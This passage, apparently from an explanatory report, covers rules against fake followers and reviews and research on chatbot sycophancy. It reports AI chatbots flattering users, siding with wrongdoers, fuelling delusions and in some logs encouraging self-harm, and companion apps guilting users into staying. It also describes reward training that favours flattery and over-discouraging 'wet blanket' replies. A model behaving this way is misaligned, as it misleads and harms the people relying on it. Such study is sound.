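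These indicators include followers, likes, views, shares and comments. They are fake if they come from bots, hijacked accounts, accounts with no real person behind them or accounts that use someone's details without consent. The definition also covers any others that do not reflect a real person's or organisation's "activities, opinions, findings, or experiences". It is less clear whether it covers a follow from a real person who was paid a dollar, since that person did follow the account, though not out of approval.

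A buyer breaks the rule only if they knew or should have known that the indicators were fake, and if the indicators materially misrepresent the buyer's influence or importance for a commercial purpose. A singer who knowingly buys followers to win bookings is liable. She would not be liable if she bought them just to enjoy the number, although she would still be breaking most platforms' rules. In guidance for businesses, FTC staff explain that a company that unknowingly gets fake followers from a promotional campaign it paid for is not liable unless there were warning signs. This part of the rule also does not cover a company that hires an influencer who happens to have fake followers.

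The rule does not ban insincere praise as such. According to the same guidance, its ban on false reviews covers lies about what happened when someone used a product, but not lies about whether they liked it. A business still may not pay for reviews on condition that they are positive.

Enforcement has so far focused on reviews. The FTC sent warnings to ten companies on 22 December 2025, according to KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026). The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), a template with the companies' names left out, mentions fake followers in its summary of the rule, but its example of misconduct is about reviews. The letter threatens penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

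In an April 2026 case, the FTC alleged that TruHeight, which sold supplements meant to make children taller, had published thousands of five-star reviews written by its own employees. Truth in Advertising's *Ad or Not* reports a further allegation that the company bought more than 150 fake profiles, which used chatbots such as ChatGPT to comment on its Facebook and Instagram pages. The FTC later finalised an order with a $4 million judgment, of which TruHeight had to pay $750,000, according to MyChesCo's *FTC Bars TruHeight Growth Claims, Imposes $750,000 Payment*. That payment also settled allegations about the supplements themselves, so it was not a penalty for fake comments alone.

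In May 2026 the Department of Justice and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service under the same rule. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* describes a company that posed as a local repair business but employed no technicians. Unlike Devumi, neither defendant sold followers to other people.

In April 2025 Britain became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms, the equipment behind the trade. Prosecutors can act against the farm itself without having to show what the eventual buyer of a follower knew. But sellers can switch to phone numbers from other countries. By September 2025, after Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, vendors had stopped offering Russian numbers, but those based in Russia still sold foreign ones. Britain's ban might likewise raise the price of British WhatsApp accounts without much affecting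 the price of an Instagram follower.

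## Chatbots that praise their users

People buy followers mostly to impress others, but usually only the user sees a chatbot's praise, and the user may believe it. A chatbot can tell someone within seconds that their short story is beautifully written, although no reader has enjoyed it. AI researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency of an AI model to agree with, affirm or flatter its user more than the facts warrant.

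Most chatbots run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a conversation. Nobody has shown that such a model thinks well or badly of its users. Even if it did, sycophantic praise would be poor evidence of its opinion, because a user gets much the same praise for a bad story as for a good one.

### Praise, agreement and warmth

Sycophancy covers several behaviours that can occur separately. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he plans to skip his sister's wedding because of an old quarrel. The reply may praise him ("You've clearly thought hard about this"), agree with him ("You're right not to go") or sound warm ("That must be painful"). A good friend might praise him warmly and still tell him to go. A curt reply that he is right could do him more harm than the friend's answer, even though it contains no praise or warmth.

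A chatbot can even affirm a user by contradicting him. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who says he thinks he did something wrong, and a chatbot that replies that he did what was right for him. The reply disagrees with his statement but tells him what he wants to hear.

These behaviours also influence one another. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher trained several language models to sound warmer, and reported that the warmer versions made more mistakes and more often agreed with users' false beliefs (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, 2026). Researchers who measure only one of the three behaviours may therefore miss the others or mistake their effects for those of the behaviour being measured.

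### How training rewards flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. A model first learns to predict text and then to imitate a broad set of ideal answers. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the reward for each answer combines several signals, including whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

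Because nobody can write a formula for a quality like tact, developers often show people two answers, ask which is better and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model can score far more answers than people could read, but it also learns the raters' biases. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) analysed thousands of such comparisons and found that matching the user's views was among the features that best predicted which answer people preferred.

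Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Reward models usually express a preference as a difference in score, equal to the natural logarithm of the odds. If people choose a flattering answer over a candid one 55 times in 100, the difference is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training then pushes the model towards high scores, usually with a penalty for straying far from its earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best compromise is

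new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(difference/β)

Suppose the model originally flattered half its users, or odds of 1 to 1. With β at 0.1, the odds become about 7.4 to 1, so it flatters 88% of them. With β at 0.05, which is a weaker penalty, it flatters 98%. Under this formula, raters who barely prefer flattery can produce a model that flatters almost everyone, though real training rarely reaches this ideal compromise and developers can add signals that reward candour.

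### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

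The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

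An invented example shows how this could happen even if no single signal is faulty. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while the thumbs data score them 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs data count for 10% of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.96 to 0.81. If they count for half, the flattering answer wins by 0.85 to 0.80. The two answers tie when the thumbs data count for 40%. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights or the results of removing one change at a time, and it called its explanation an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs data contributed.

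Before OpenAI released the update, the automatic tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests that decided whether to launch measured sycophancy. The company went ahead because of the users' response, and later described this as "the wrong call". Users' approval had also influenced the training. If their taste for agreement helped to cause the fault, asking whether they liked the result was unlikely to reveal it.

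OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how a user feels just after reading an answer, before acting on it by, say, quitting a job or sending an angry letter. This signal of the user's approval became less reliable to the developer when training made it a target, as Goodhart's law predicts.

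The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let poor behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good, and to give its testers' impressions more weight. It planned to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, but kept it available to paying customers after many users objected. GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*.

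### How often chatbots take the user's side

Between March and August 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and several that anyone can download. They measured how often each model endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The prompts were ordinary requests for advice, posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature.

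| Material | People who endorsed the action | Models that did so, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 39% | about 87% |
| 2,000 posts whose authors Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful acts | not measured | 47% |

The study's best-known finding, that models affirm users' actions 50% more than people do, comes from the requests for advice. The researchers' chart shows differences from the human rate of 39%, so the 50% appears to mean percentage points, with models endorsing users more than twice as often as people did. However, the researchers counted only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected an action, which left about 885 replies to these requests for a typical model, less than a third of the total.

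In one of the Reddit posts, someone asked whether it was wrong to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o answered, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable." The Decoder reproduces the exchange.

The 51% figure alone doesn't show how informative a model's approval is. Reddit had judged every poster in that set to be in the wrong, and the models had to give a bare verdict on these posts, so a coin toss would have cleared half the posters. Measuring how informative the approval is also requires knowing how often a model clears people who behaved well. If it cleared 90% of them, its approval would raise a person's chance of being in the right from 50% to about 64%. If it cleared only 51%, its approval would carry no information, but the fault would be poor judgement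 rather than flattery.

### What developers have measured since

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used software to search a million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026, and found about 38,000 in which users asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total and about a third of the sycophantic ones.

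This 9% can't be compared directly with the 51% of Reddit's wrongdoers that the models cleared, because Anthropic's sample included every kind of personal question, and many of the people asking had presumably done nothing wrong. Its grader also used a single score for whether Claude pushed back, kept to its position, spoke frankly and praised ideas in proportion to their merit, so the result doesn't separate lavish praise from excessive agreement.

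Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user objected to its answers, and in 9% of the others. Anthropic therefore wrote artificial conversations about relationships in which users objected in similar ways. Claude produced two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them for training. The company then tested its models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. The company had changed other things between the two models, so it could not tell how much the new training helped.

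Training a chatbot to flatter less can make it too negative. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" answers, meaning answers that were too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Someone with a good idea can't learn that it is good from a chatbot that discourages everyone, any more than from one that praises everyone.

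OpenAI has also reported progress with GPT-5. In early tests with live users, sycophancy became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*. These figures are relative changes and don't measure how common sycophancy still was.

In October 2025 OpenAI introduced a test of whether its models encourage unhealthy emotional dependence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives results from August for long, deliberately difficult conversations with simulated users. In these, 96.1% of the new model's messages complied with the company's policy, compared with 98.9% for its predecessor. The new model's violation rate was more than three times as high, though the difference was not statistically significant and OpenAI saw no increase among real users. The document lists no separate test for sycophancy,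 which the dependence test could miss because a chatbot can praise bad poems without making anyone dependent on it.

### After one conversation

Cheng and colleagues also ran two preregistered experiments, publishing their plans before collecting data. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dilemma from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and another to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

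The table shows how people who got the supportive version differed from those who got the critical one. Most ratings used a scale from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined dilemma | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.04 points (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.45 points (28%) | −0.49 points (10%) |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +6% | +8% |
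| Trust in its moral character | +6% | +9% |
| Intention to use it again | +13% | +13% |

Repairing the conflict meant apologising, doing something to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the final version of the study in *Science* under the same title, with a third experiment that brought the total to 2,405 people. In messages to the other person in the dilemma, 75% of participants who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one.

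In the imagined dilemmas, the researchers varied the warmth of the reply separately from its verdict. A friendly tone made no difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Agreement evidently changed their judgement, so making a chatbot sound more formal would do little to solve the problem.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so the gap of 0.49 points could mean that support made people less willing to make amends, that criticism made them more willing, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that people often took attempts at neutral replies as approval. The change in the second experiment is also hard to call a mistake. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts and nobody heard the other side, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may not have owed an apology.

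A smaller experiment suggests that ordinary chatbots are closer to validating than to challenging. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article about people's preference for agreeable AI, reports that Hall and Hart assigned 438 people to discuss a relationship problem with a validating chatbot, a challenging one or a popular model with its usual settings. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those given the challenging one felt they had learned more and explained their thoughts at greater length. The unmodified model's results were close to the validating one's on both enjoyment and effort.

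### After three weeks

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing neutral chatbot. Its five studies involved 3,075 Americans and used the same instructions on tone for every version of the chatbot. The sycophantic version supported the user's views, while the neutral one set out several perspectives without taking sides. A second step removed any validating language from the neutral version's replies. This may have removed some praise and comfort as well as agreement, so the comparison does not completely separate the three.

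In one study, 592 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two chatbots, then imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand them, by 0.18 standard deviations. If the answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic chatbot would expect more effort than a randomly chosen user of the neutral one about 55% of the time. Users of the sycophantic chatbot also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough, by 0.26 standard deviations.

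The longest study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. People in three of the groups each had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a fourth group had no chatbot. The researchers chose topics involving something unwise the user had done or was considering, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, because flattery would matter most there.

By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations). The sycophantic chatbot group also rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (0.20 standard deviations), though they spent no less time with other people.

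Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People felt better understood by those around them than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points in the neutral group but only 0.13 in the sycophantic group. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not vary the feeling of being understood separately from everything else the chatbot did. The result about effort is also narrower than the title suggests, because it comes from a single conversation and concerns what people expected. Nobody has shown that talking to friends actually became harder, or that these small effects grow over months of use.

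Some of the expected harms did not appear. The sycophantic chatbot had no measurable effect on people's intellectual humility or on whether they rated themselves above the average person. In a further experiment, 1,099 people each had one conversation with a chatbot about a conflict. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to a neutral one. Some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the critical chatbot. But the experiments measured different outcomes, and people can become surer that they acted well without blaming anyone else.

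The team also let 500 people briefly try all three versions without labels, then asked which one they would like to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

### Delusional spirals

In the worst reported cases, users and chatbots built up false beliefs together over thousands of messages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 such users, an average of more than 20,000 each. Some believed they had discovered faster-than-light travel or made a machine conscious.

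In 37.5% of its messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. It told one user that an idea could become intellectual property worth billions. In 3.6%, it claimed that other people admired the user or soon would. Unlike ordinary compliments, these messages gave false reports of what other people thought.

All 19 logs came from users who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or from those users' families. Many belonged to a support group, and journalists had referred others. The researchers left out logs that showed no signs of delusion. The 37.5% therefore comes from conversations that went badly, mostly with GPT-4o, and can't be used to estimate how many conversations go badly. The study also had no comparison group. If chatbots used equally grand language with contented users, that language would be a weaker explanation for the delusions.

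The grading was also imperfect. Another language model labelled the messages, and it agreed with the majority of human graders on 78% of a sample. Its six labels for sycophancy included summarising what the user had just said, which good counsellors also do. The finding that most of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic is therefore weaker evidence of flattery than the figure for grand significance.

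Conversations lasted more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. Affection may have kept people talking, or people who were going to talk for hours may have been more likely to become affectionate. The logs also contain 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of these cases, but encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

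Telling chatbots not to simply agree may prevent some of this. Lee reports a simulation at the Georgia Institute of Technology in which this instruction reduced the number of replies that went along with delusions by 73.8%. But simulated users, unlike real ones, cannot leave for a more agreeable chatbot.

### Companion chatbots

Developers of general assistants gain when people come back, but many of their customers pay for work such as programming, where flattery wastes time and a bad answer soon causes trouble. People use companion chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support, so attachment is much of what they pay for. Suppose a companion app charges $10 a month and 10% of its subscribers cancel each month. The average subscriber stays ten months and pays $100. If more affectionate messages cut cancellations to 8%, the average subscriber stays 12.5 months and pays $125.

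*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (Julian De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) found that when users said goodbye to popular companion apps, the chatbots tried to delay them in more than a third of cases, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something. Under pressure from lawsuits and regulators, companies have restricted some uses by children. Moore and colleagues note that Character.AI, which hosts chatbots with invented personalities, announced an end to open-ended role-play for users under 18. OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to engage in romantic role-play with teenagers or present itself as a substitute for real relationships.

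The case for companion chatbots rests partly on experiments. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and other colleagues found that people felt less lonely after talking to one. The improvement was about as large as after talking to another person and larger than after watching videos. In a week-long study, people again felt less lonely after their daily conversations.

Relief immediately after a chat does not necessarily last. In *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot ...?* (2026), Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues studied new university students over two weeks. Those who exchanged messages with a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely, while chatting with the supportive chatbot reduced loneliness no more than writing a short diary entry. These students could meet people fairly easily. Someone who is housebound or recently bereaved may have no such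 peer to write to, and their realistic alternative to a chatbot may be talking to no one.

There is also evidence of more serious benefits. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders more than being on a waiting list did. That chatbot followed therapeutic methods, so the result is not evidence that flattery helps. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app, and 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Like the 19 users with delusions, these students are not typical chatbot users, and nobody knows what would have happened to them without Replika.

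None of this shows that companions need to be sycophantic. De Freitas and colleagues found that feeling heard was especially important in reducing loneliness, and a chatbot can listen attentively and then disagree. In practice, though, it may be hard to make people feel heard without agreeing with them, since the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' study felt better understood by the chatbot that took their side.

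### Users who notice the flattery

Many people find the praise merely annoying. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments collected from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT between July and December 2025. Users complained about answers that opened with "Beautiful" or "Perfect" before getting to the point. Some tested the chatbot by proposing business ideas they knew were bad or pretending to be somebody else. Others told it to be blunt or checked its answers against another model.

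About 9% of the discussion expressed serious concern, for example that ChatGPT encouraged people to cut themselves off from friends, and 1.4% was about addiction. These are rough estimates from counting words in posts that the researchers found by searching for terms such as "flattery". People who never noticed the flattery would not have written about it.

The complaints were often about praise, which is easier to recognise as flattery than agreement is. A user who is annoyed by "What a brilliant question" may still accept the verdict that follows. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or honest.

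Noshin and colleagues also found that users who were isolated, recovering from trauma or struggling with their mental health often sought affirmation deliberately, and some found it comforting. The researchers conclude that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. Their evidence shows that these users valued the replies, but it doesn't show whether the comfort came from the agreement or from having kind replies available at any hour.

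## Approval that the recipient knows to be fake

Knowing that approval is fake does not always stop people from enjoying it. Nero enjoyed applause from men he had recruited himself, and some people ask a chatbot for affirmation although they know that software writes it. Psychologists have studied how people respond to fake approval using praise, exclusion, laughter and sympathy, and their results seem at first to conflict.

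### Two routes from a cue to a feeling

A compliment can please because it leads the recipient to believe that someone thinks well of them. A novelist who reads a kind review concludes that the reviewer admired her book. If she then learns that her publisher wrote the review, she no longer has any reason to believe this, and her pleasure should disappear too.

A compliment may also please people before they consider what it means, because smiles and kind words have so often come with friendship and help. Part of this reaction may be innate. Knowing that the compliment is fake might not stop it, just as someone who has measured the two lines in a visual illusion and found them equal still sees one as longer.

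A simple formula combines the two routes:

pleasure = b × p + c

In this model, the pleasure a cue gives is b × p + c, where p is how much the cue raises the recipient's estimate of the chance that someone esteems them, b is how much they care about being esteemed, and c is their direct reaction to the cue. Suppose b is 10 and c is 2. A compliment that raises the estimate from 50% to 90% gives 10 × 0.4 + 2 = 6 units of pleasure. A compliment that the recipient knows to be fake doesn't change the estimate, so it gives only 2 units.

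The routes may also differ in speed. *Ostracism* (Williams, 2007) reviews research on how people react when others ignore or exclude them. It describes an immediate, painful reflex, followed by a reflective stage in which people consider who left them out and why. If approval works in a similar way, knowing that it is fake should matter less in the first few seconds than later.

### Praise from a computer and a department store

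In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work with a computer on a cooperative task. One group received praise presented as sincere, another received praise they knew was unrelated to their performance, and the rest received neutral remarks. Compared with the people who received neutral remarks, the second group was in a better mood, enjoyed the interaction more and thought better of the computer. Their answers resembled those of the group given supposedly sincere praise.

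They also rated their own performance more highly, which is odd if they had dismissed the praise as uninformative. Some may have suspected that the computer was right about them anyway. If they did, the experiment did not rule out that the praise worked because they believed it.

Each group had only about 14 people. By the rule of thumb used earlier for the Twitter experiment, groups this small give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 1.07 standard deviations. So sincere praise could have been noticeably more pleasant than meaningless praise without the experiment detecting it.

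In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to today's chatbots. They suggest that people treat computers as social actors without thinking about it, so flattery from a machine may work much as it does from a person. They don't test this theory.

Shops also flatter people they have never met. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, HKUST (2010), describes experiments in which Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta gave people a department store leaflet that praised their fashion sense. The store knew nothing about their clothes and plainly wanted their money. Some participants had five seconds to answer each question about the store and leaflet, while others had no time limit. The hurried group thought much better of the leaflet and found the store more sincere than the others did.

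In another experiment, people chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet had not flattered them. Of those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who chose three days later. If people would otherwise have split evenly between the stores, those who chose immediately discounted almost all of the flattery.

Chan and Sengupta's explanation is that people held two attitudes at once, a quick favourable one and a corrected one, and that the correction faded first. The American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals* reproduces their conclusion that the quick attitude had more influence on what people did. But the participants may have forgotten the leaflet by the time they chose and kept only a vague good impression of the store. In that case, the result doesn't show that flattery works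 on people who are thinking about its insincerity. The samples may also have been small. One of the studies used 55 students, according to HKUST's *The Business of Emotion*. In a coupon experiment of that size, the gap between 54% and 80% would come to about seven people.

A third experiment gave participants bad news about the store, such as high prices or a limited range. This lowered their considered opinion of it but not their quick reaction. Flattery had no such effect on people who had first written about one of their own good qualities. This suggests that the compliment pleased the others because they wanted to think well of themselves. A reader who already believes she has excellent taste can enjoy being told so without believing that the store admires her.

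### Exclusion by a computer

Exclusion experiments avoid that problem, because people are unlikely to think that where a computer throws a ball fairly reflects their merits. Most use Cyberball, an on-screen game in which the participant and two or more other players throw a ball to one another. The program controls the other players, though participants usually believe they are people. In the exclusion version, the participant gets the ball once or twice at the start and then never again.

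*The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink et al., 2015) pooled 120 Cyberball studies with 11,869 participants. On average, exclusion changed people's feelings and behaviour by more than 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen excluded player would feel worse than a randomly chosen included one about 84% of the time.

Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004), in *How low can you go?*, tried to make exclusion so trivial that it would stop hurting. They first convinced some participants that the other players in a game were controlled by a computer. When the computer left them out, these participants reported lower self-esteem and a weaker sense of belonging, control and meaningful existence. The effect was about as large as it was for participants who thought real people had excluded them. In a second study, the researchers also told some participants that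 the other players, human or computer, were following a script, and exclusion was still about as unpleasant.

Later work with robots and with advance warnings fits this pattern. *Excluded by Robots* (Erel, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) found that people felt rejected and ignored after being excluded by robots that looked nothing like humans. In *Expecting Exclusion* (Jauch, Büttner and colleagues), some participants were told beforehand that the other players would probably leave them out. The warning seemed to make exclusion hurt less in the first of four studies, but the other three did not confirm this, and an analysis of all 1,159 participants found no meaningful benefit. The researchers had decided in advance that a benefit smaller than 0.3 or 0.4 standard deviations would not matter, so the warning may still have helped slightly.

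Some of the distress may not be social, however. A player who never gets the ball has nothing to do, so she is describing the game accurately when she reports a loss of control.

Cyberball's usual instructions may also weaken the effect of knowing that the other players are fake. Researchers present the game as an exercise in mental visualisation and ask people to picture the other players and their surroundings. Williams reports that when he and a colleague left out these instructions and removed the human features from a similar game, exclusion caused no distress, except among participants who thought of the players as acting by choice. Like Smith's boastful liar, people may respond to what they imagine even when they know it is false.

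The results for exclusion may not carry over to approval. Williams argues that missing a real rejection harmed early humans far more than reacting to an imaginary one, so evolution favoured oversensitivity to rejection. That reasoning does not apply to false approval. Someone who mistook flattery for friendship might later depend on allies they did not have, so a little suspicion would have been useful. A computer's rejection could therefore hurt people even if its praise did nothing for them.

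### Recorded laughter

Recorded laughter signals approval of a joke, not of the listener. Platow, Haslam and colleagues (2005), in *It's not funny if they're laughing*, played people a comedy performance with or without recorded laughter, and varied who they believed the audience was. The laughter affected them only when they thought it came from members of their own group.

If the sound had worked by itself, the identity of the audience should not have mattered, so this experiment favours the view that laughter works through what listeners believe about it. But the researchers varied whose laughter people thought they were hearing, not whether they thought it was genuine. A viewer who thinks that people like her once laughed at something may not much mind that a producer added the recording later.

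A later experiment found that the kind of laughter also matters. Neuroscience News' *Canned laughter works and makes 'dad jokes' funny* describes how researchers at University College London had people rate 40 feeble jokes from 1 to 7, then added laughter. People found the jokes funnier with it. Even forced laughter helped a little, but Susanne Bard of *Scientific American* reports that involuntary laughter raised the ratings more.

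### The same words under another name

Chatbots allow a cleaner test of belief, because researchers can show everyone the same sympathetic message and change only its stated author. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) gave people replies from either a person or an AI system and labelled each one as human or AI. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did. But the same reply made people feel less heard if they believed it came from AI.

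*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that people in this experiment felt equally heard by the AI and by the human when the labels were accurate.

| | Recipient thinks a person wrote it | Recipient thinks AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the reply | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| A person wrote the reply | 5.0 | 4.5 |

When labeled honestly, the AI's reply and the human's reply both score 5.0, because the AI's better wording adds half a point and the AI label takes half a point away. A company that wanted users to feel as heard as possible would pass its AI off as human, which would raise the score to 5.5.

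Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) found the same penalty in nine studies with 6,282 people. All the replies came from AI, but participants rated them as more empathetic when the researchers attributed them to a person. Participants also felt more positive emotions and fewer negative ones after a supposedly human reply. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports a study in which participants also said how much they suspected the "human" author of using AI to edit the reply. The more they suspected it, the less empathetic they found the reply, so a human label can fail to reassure people who suspect that AI was involved.

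The penalty is usually modest. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated medical advice as 0.27 standard deviations more empathetic when they thought a human, rather than AI, had written it. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of the "human" version would rate it higher than a random reader of the "AI" version would rate theirs about 58 times in 100. Readers also rated the "human" version 0.28 standard deviations more reliable, but no easier to understand, so the AI label did not lower every rating. Advice labeled as coming from a human working with AI was rated no better than advice labeled as coming from AI alone.

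People also discount a chatbot's flattery when it is excessive. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* reports an experiment in which people discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. They found the chatbot less genuine when it both changed its position to agree with them and complimented them. In Srinivasan's experiment, Reddit users who suspected bots reacted similarly to an excess of cheerful comments.

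#### When the label helps

A label that identifies the author as AI can also have advantages, because a listener with no opinions cannot look down on anyone, even though it cannot esteem them. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies with 3,341 Americans who received support after minor slights such as a rude remark. In the first two, participants who believed the support came from AI worried less about what the supporter thought of them than those who believed it came from a colleague or stranger, and they felt better as a result. A third study found the same after real conversations with AI and with people.

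The other three studies found that people expected little empathy from AI and were pleasantly surprised. That advantage may shrink as people get used to chatbots. Raveendhran and Foulk also measured feelings immediately after each conversation, so the benefit could have faded within hours.

Some of the benefit of talking to a machine does not depend on its replies. *Third-party evaluators* describes an earlier experiment in which people who talked about their feelings for 25 minutes benefited to a similar extent whether they believed they were talking to a person or to AI. Putting a problem into words may help no matter who is listening.

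### Why both sets of results can be true

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the researchers made different comparisons. In the formula above, a compliment that the recipient knows to be fake gives 2 units of pleasure, no compliment gives 0 and one that seems sincere gives 6. The fake compliment therefore gives more pleasure than silence but two-thirds less than the compliment that seems sincere. Fogg and Nass's main result compares fake compliments with silence, while the label experiments compare them with compliments that seem sincere.

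Fogg and Nass's experiment compared neutral remarks, praise that people knew to be meaningless and praise that they believed, but it was too small to distinguish the effects of the two kinds of praise. If the true difference were 0.27 standard deviations, as in the study of medical advice, the rule of thumb gives 16/0.27², or about 220 people in each group, so an experiment with all three conditions would need about 660 people.

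The participants also knew different things. Fogg and Nass's knew that the praise did not depend on their work, while those in the label experiments believed that no person had written the message. A chess program's rating of a move as excellent is useful even though the program doesn't admire the player. Someone may likewise accept that a chatbot feels nothing and still treat its praise of their short story as an expert opinion. The praise then pleases them because they take it as information about the story, and only evidence that the chatbot is sycophantic would spoil it.

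Timing explains less than the two-route account predicts. Chan and Sengupta's results with hurried participants suggest that people need time to apply what they know. But Rubin and colleagues' labels affected emotions as well as considered ratings. Hartgerink and colleagues, who include Williams, found that circumstances could change the effect of exclusion on both the first and last measurements. The time between exclusion and the last measurement did not change the size of the effect. They called the support for Williams's claim that the immediate reaction resists such influences "tenuous". Knowledge probably weakens some quick reactions but not others.

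*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports that people tend to seek sympathy from a human when they have the choice. Someone who wanted only soothing words would choose the AI's better-written messages, but someone who wants another person to care about them might accept a clumsier message to get that. Experiments that assign people to a human or a chatbot can show how each one makes them feel, but not which one they would have chosen.

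### SocialAI

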